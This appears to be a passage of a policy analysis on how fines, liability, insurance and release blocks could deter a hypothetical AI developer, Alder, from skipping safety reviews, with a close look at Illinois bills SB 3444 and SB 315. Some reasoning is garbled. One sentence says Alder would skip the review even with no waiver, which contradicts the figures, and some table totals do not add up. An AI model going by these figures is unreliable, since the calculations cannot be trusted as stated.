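The stronger argument that no such treaty can be reached concerns the US and Chinese governments. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations allow. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each then has a reason to refuse terms that might lock in the two countries' current positions. A formal treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. A president could sign an executive agreement without that vote, but a successor could withdraw from it just as easily.

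A severe accident could change this. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 2001 as shocks that led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, in the first case between bitter rivals. In Tan's model, an accident would help only if it changed what each government expected to gain by racing. Even then, most of the verification technology would be years from ready unless governments had already started developing it. Until it was ready, they would have to rely on inspectors counting chips, interviews with staff and their own spies.

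## Combining the instruments and testing the result

Alder gains $4 billion by skipping review, which is more than it can expect to lose from the fine, the damages or the insurance surcharge alone. A government can use all three at once, but the combined cost to Alder isn't simply their sum, because one instrument can weaken another.

### Why regulation and liability work better together

Before he described the judgment-proof problem, Steven Shavell asked which dangers a society should control through regulation and which through liability. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), published in a law journal in 1984, gives four considerations. The last column applies them to Alder.

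| Consideration | What it favours | Alder's case |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the danger | Liability, if the company knows more than the regulator | Alder knows its own model best, though a government institute may know more about dangers common to all models |
| Whether the company can pay | Regulation, if it can't | Alder has $200 billion, and the accident would cost $500 billion |
| Whether victims will sue | Regulation, if they may not | Victims have trouble tracing the harm and win only half the time |
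| Administrative cost | Liability, because courts act only after harm | A regulator has only a few developers to check |

Shavell works out how to combine the two in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends x on care, which lowers the chance a(x) of an accident costing h. Society wants it to minimise x + a(x)h. But a company with assets y, whose victims sue with probability q, minimises

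x + a(x) × q × min(h, y).

If the chance that a court finds Alder liable, q, is 50%, the last part is 0.5 × $200 billion, or $100 billion. Alder therefore takes the level of care appropriate to a $100 billion accident.

Combining regulation with liability is usually better than using either alone. The regulator in the model can't tell which companies are the most dangerous, so it sets one standard to suit the average, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the most dangerous ones. Liability gives the dangerous companies a reason to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can lower the standard and spare the safe ones some expense.

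Shavell finds an exception, which seems to fit AI, where liability adds nothing to regulation. If companies can pay for very little of the harm, or victims rarely sue, no company does more than the standard requires. A standard suited to an average accident of more than $100 billion would have this effect on Alder. But Shavell assumes that every company obeys the standard. When a developer can skip its review unnoticed, the prospect of damages gives it another reason to obey, so liability is still useful.

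Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, consider liability especially promising for extreme risks, because nobody yet knows which precautions a regulator should require. Shavell's model suggests that liability is less promising for them, because companies can't pay for the harm. Liability has to cover unknown dangers, since a regulator can't require a test that nobody has invented. But a required test is more reliable for a known danger that could bankrupt the developer.

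### Adding up the costs

If the regulator proves that Alder skipped its review, it imposes a fine of 2.1, which is 3% of Alder's turnover. If the insurer finds out, it adds a surcharge of 0.2. Alder also expects to pay damages of 2, whether or not anyone noticed the skipped review before the accident. If the regulator and the insurer each have a probability p of finding out, skipping the review costs Alder an expected 2 + 2.3p.

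| Detection probability (p) | Expected fine and surcharge | Expected damages | Total | Does Alder review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 2 | 2.58 | No |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 2 | 3.15 | No |
| 0.87 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Indifferent |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2 | 4.3 | Yes |

If every developer had to file its records before release, a regulator might be able to prove 87% of the cases in which a developer skipped a review, but it is very unlikely to prove that share of the cases in which the review was superficial.

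The calculation favours the rule by assuming that Alder cares only about average profit, that the regulator never punishes a developer that did its review, and that Alder pays at once. If a developer that did its review faced a 10% chance of a false finding against it, p would have to be 0.97. If Alder earns 15% a year on its money and pays the damages after five years, they are worth only about 1 today, and the total stays below 4 even when detection is certain.

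The next table shows the smallest p that deters skipping for different values of the release-first gain and Alder's assets, with the fine and the surcharge held fixed.

| Alder's assets | Gain of 3 | Gain of 4 | Gain of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.87 | Impossible | Impossible |
| $200 billion | 0.43 | 0.87 | Impossible |
| $300 billion | 0 | 0.43 | 0.87 |

If the gain rises by $1 billion, Alder needs another $100 billion of assets for the same p to deter it. A regulator that slightly underestimates the gain could therefore think its scheme works when no level of detection would make it work.

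Smaller developers are harder to deter because fines and damages both shrink with company size. A company with a turnover of $10 billion and assets of $30 billion would face a fine of 0.3 and expected damages of 0.3. With the same surcharge of 0.2, skipping the review would cost it at most 0.8, but it could still gain 4 if its model is as good as Alder's.

A power to block the release changes the result much more than any of these payments. A block costs Alder 10 if Birch reviews. It also prevents the accident, so Alder expects to pay damages only if it escapes detection, and the insurer has no unreviewed model to charge for. With the fine added, skipping costs Alder 12.1p + 2(1 − p), which reaches 4 when p is about 0.2. If Birch skips and is beyond the regulator's reach, p has to be about 0.49, whereas a block alone would require certain detection.

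### How one instrument can weaken another

A fine deters less if an insurer pays it. Suppose Alder's policy repays 80% of the fine, at a premium that doesn't depend on the review. The fine then costs Alder only 0.42, and skipping the review costs at most 2.62, even when detection is certain.

Whether a company may insure against fines depends on local law. Britain's financial regulator forbids the firms it supervises to insure against its fines. An Illinois appeals court ruled in 1981 that a policy can't cover punitive damages for the policyholder's own misconduct. But many cyber policies cover regulatory fines wherever the law allows it, and courts haven't yet considered penalties under the new AI laws. A review rule should prohibit developers from insuring against its fines. It should still let them insure against ordinary damages, because that insurance helps victims get paid.

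Removing liability weakens insurance too. Weil and Arnold point out that a law requiring insurance doesn't solve this, because premiums stop reflecting the risk if companies don't have to pay for the harm they cause. If Alder were immune from claims, its insurer would expect no extra claims from an unreviewed model and would have no reason to add a surcharge. At p = 0.5, the cost of skipping would fall from 3.15 to 1.05, leaving only the fine.

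A compliance defence, which protects a developer from lawsuits if it followed certain rules, can encourage thin reviews. Suppose a thin review saves Alder as much as skipping the review and is just as dangerous, but the regulator and the insurer detect only 30% of thin reviews. Without a defence, the thin review costs Alder 2 + (0.3 × 2.3), or 2.69. With a defence that fails only when someone proves the review was thin, it costs 0.3 × (2.3 + 2), or 1.29.

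The defence rewards a developer for reviewing only under strict liability. Under negligence law, a developer that did a careful review already expects to pay no damages, and one that did no review can't use the defence.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which OpenAI backed, shows how lenient such a defence can be. As drafted, it would protect a developer from liability for incidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, or an AI system doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would lose this protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, but not if it was careless.

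To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it and publish a summary of its test results. The developer would write the protocol itself, and the bill sets no minimum standard for the tests. It could omit these steps for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated. The developer could also qualify by giving a federal agency access for testing, but the agency wouldn't have to finish testing before release.

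Weil and Arnold argue that protecting developers in return for such light requirements would be historically unusual and would greatly reduce their incentive to do anything the law doesn't expressly require. This objection is strong against SB 3444 but weaker against the narrower defence for dangers that the required tests looked for and didn't find.

A fine can also reduce the money available for damages. Alder can pay a fine of $2.1 billion and still have almost $198 billion for victims. A developer with assets of $3 billion would have only $0.9 billion left after the same fine. Legislators could avoid this by putting victims' claims ahead of the fine if the developer becomes insolvent.

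### Using one finding three times

Proof that Alder skipped its review can support a fine, a higher premium and a lawsuit. Suppose courts still find Alder liable 50% of the time when nobody has exposed the skipped review, but 90% of the time when the regulator has proved it. Expected damages are then 2 without a finding and 3.6 with one, so the total cost of skipping is

2 + 1.6p + 2.3p = 2 + 3.9p.

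Making the finding usable in court raises the total at p = 0.5 from 3.15 to 3.95 and lowers the p needed to deter Alder from 0.87 to 0.51. Raising the fine from 2.1 to 3.7 would have about the same effect.

Developers would try to prevent this. A company can often settle with a regulator by paying the fine without admitting anything, which leaves victims with little to use in court. The regulator should insist on publishing the facts it established, including the model version and the missing tests. Insurers would also benefit from these facts. They may help defend the rule, since Trout lists lobbying for stricter regulation among the ways insurers reduce their losses.

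The drawback is that everyone may rely on the same inspection. If the inspector fails to notice an inadequate review, the insurer and the court probably will too. If the inspector wrongly rejects a good review, the regulator, the insurer and the court all penalize the developer. Developers should therefore be able to appeal a finding before others use it, and insurers should do some of their own checks.

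### A test for any scheme

The table gives five questions for judging a proposed rule, contract or treaty.

| Question | What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who is outside the scheme? | Company size, country, internal use and models built by governments | A close rival can skip freely |
| What evidence would a skipped review leave? | Whether someone outside expects a particular document by a particular date | Only the developer would know |
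| How soon would someone find it? | The time from release to proof, compared with how long the head start lasts | Customers have already chosen |
| What would the developer then lose? | Fines, lost sales, damages and premiums, after any insurance | The expected loss is less than the gain |
| Who could waive the penalty? | Everyone who can drop the case, settle it, grant an exemption or change the law | One official can decide, and has a reason to please the developer |

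A good answer to one question can't make up for a very bad answer to another, because the probabilities multiply. If a scheme has a 50% chance of detecting a skipped review, a penalty of 10 and a 30% chance that someone waives the penalty, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 10 × 0.7, or 3.5. Alder would skip the review in this case, but would do it if nobody could waive the penalty.

A government might rescue a developer it considers too important to fail. A developer that expects this has less to fear from a lawsuit, as it would if some of its liability were waived. Trout calls this "charity hazard".

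It is best to apply the test twice, once to a missing review and once to a superficial one, because a scheme that deals well with missing reviews can have little effect on superficial ones.

### A large developer in Illinois in 2028

Suppose Alder skips the review and releases a model in Illinois in February 2028. By then, the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require Alder to publish and follow a safety framework and to hire an outside auditor every year.

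The Act covers Alder but may not cover some close rivals. Its definition of a developer excludes government bodies. The main duties depend on the previous year's revenue, so a start-up whose sales rise sharply in 2028 could avoid them until 2029. Smaller developers of frontier models still have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the section that sets the main fines applies only to large developers.

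The evidence depends largely on what Alder has promised. Alder writes its own framework, as in California, so it can comply by doing only a brief assessment if that is all it promised. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments by the day of release. Anyone can see the violation if it leaves these out, and inventing them would be making a false statement.

Alder doesn't have to send the state its test logs or a hash of the model. The auditor can see unredacted material, but if it reports in mid-December, the state may not receive even a redacted copy of the report until mid-January 2029, eleven months after release. The attorney general would then still have to bring a case.

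An employee could expose the skipped review much sooner. The Act protects staff responsible for safety risks if they go to the attorney general, and it amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect other employees who report violations in good faith. Such a report is probably the state's best chance to act while Alder still has its head start.

The scheme clearly fails because Alder would lose too little. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Suppose a court finds that Alder broke its framework, published an inadequate report and lied about its compliance. If the court counts these as three successive violations, the fines total at most $7 million, or 0.175% of Alder's gain. The Act also gives the state no power to suspend the model for lack of a review.

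Lawsuits would cost Alder far more. The Act doesn't let victims sue over a violation itself, but it leaves their other legal rights in place, so they could still sue for negligence. Illinois courts generally treat breaking a safety law as evidence of negligence, though no court has yet decided whether this Act counts as such a law.

| Cost of skipping in Illinois, in billions of dollars | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
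|---|---|---|
| Fines | 0.0035 | 0.007 |
| Insurance surcharge, if Alder has a $20 billion policy | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Damages, if courts make no use of the finding | 2 | 2 |
| Extra damages, if courts do use it | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Total | 2.9 | 3.81 |

Alder would skip the review even if detection were certain and courts used the finding. Almost all of the deterrence comes from ordinary liability law. The Act would therefore help most through the evidence it could give victims, but the public sees only a redacted audit report. The auditor's working papers are also exempt from public records requests when the state holds them, so victims would need a court order to get them.

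State officials could also waive the fine. Only the attorney general can sue for it, so one elected official can decline to bring a case or can settle it for a small sum. The state's emergency management agency can accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of the Act. The Illinois General Assembly limited this exemption to federal standards that are substantially equivalent, including on outside audits, and made breaking those standards a violation of the Act. These limits are a reasonable safeguard, although the agency decides what counts as equivalent.

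The federal government could also try to override the Act. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is probably right that an executive order can't do so alone, but a lawsuit can still pressure a state. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

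Congress has clearer authority. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would bar new state requirements for outside audits but leave generally applicable law in place, which probably includes negligence. Illinois victims could then still sue Alder, but might lose the audit that would help them prove their case. Representative Trahan's planned federal floor would avoid this, though she hadn't released the full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

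Illinois could make skipping unprofitable by requiring developers to file the review records before release and raising the maximum fine to 3% of turnover. If the state and the insurer then detected 90% of missing reviews, skipping would cost Alder 2 + (0.9 × 2.3), or 4.07, even if courts made no use of the finding. That is barely more than the gain of 4. A thin review that they detected only 30% of the time would cost Alder just 2.69.
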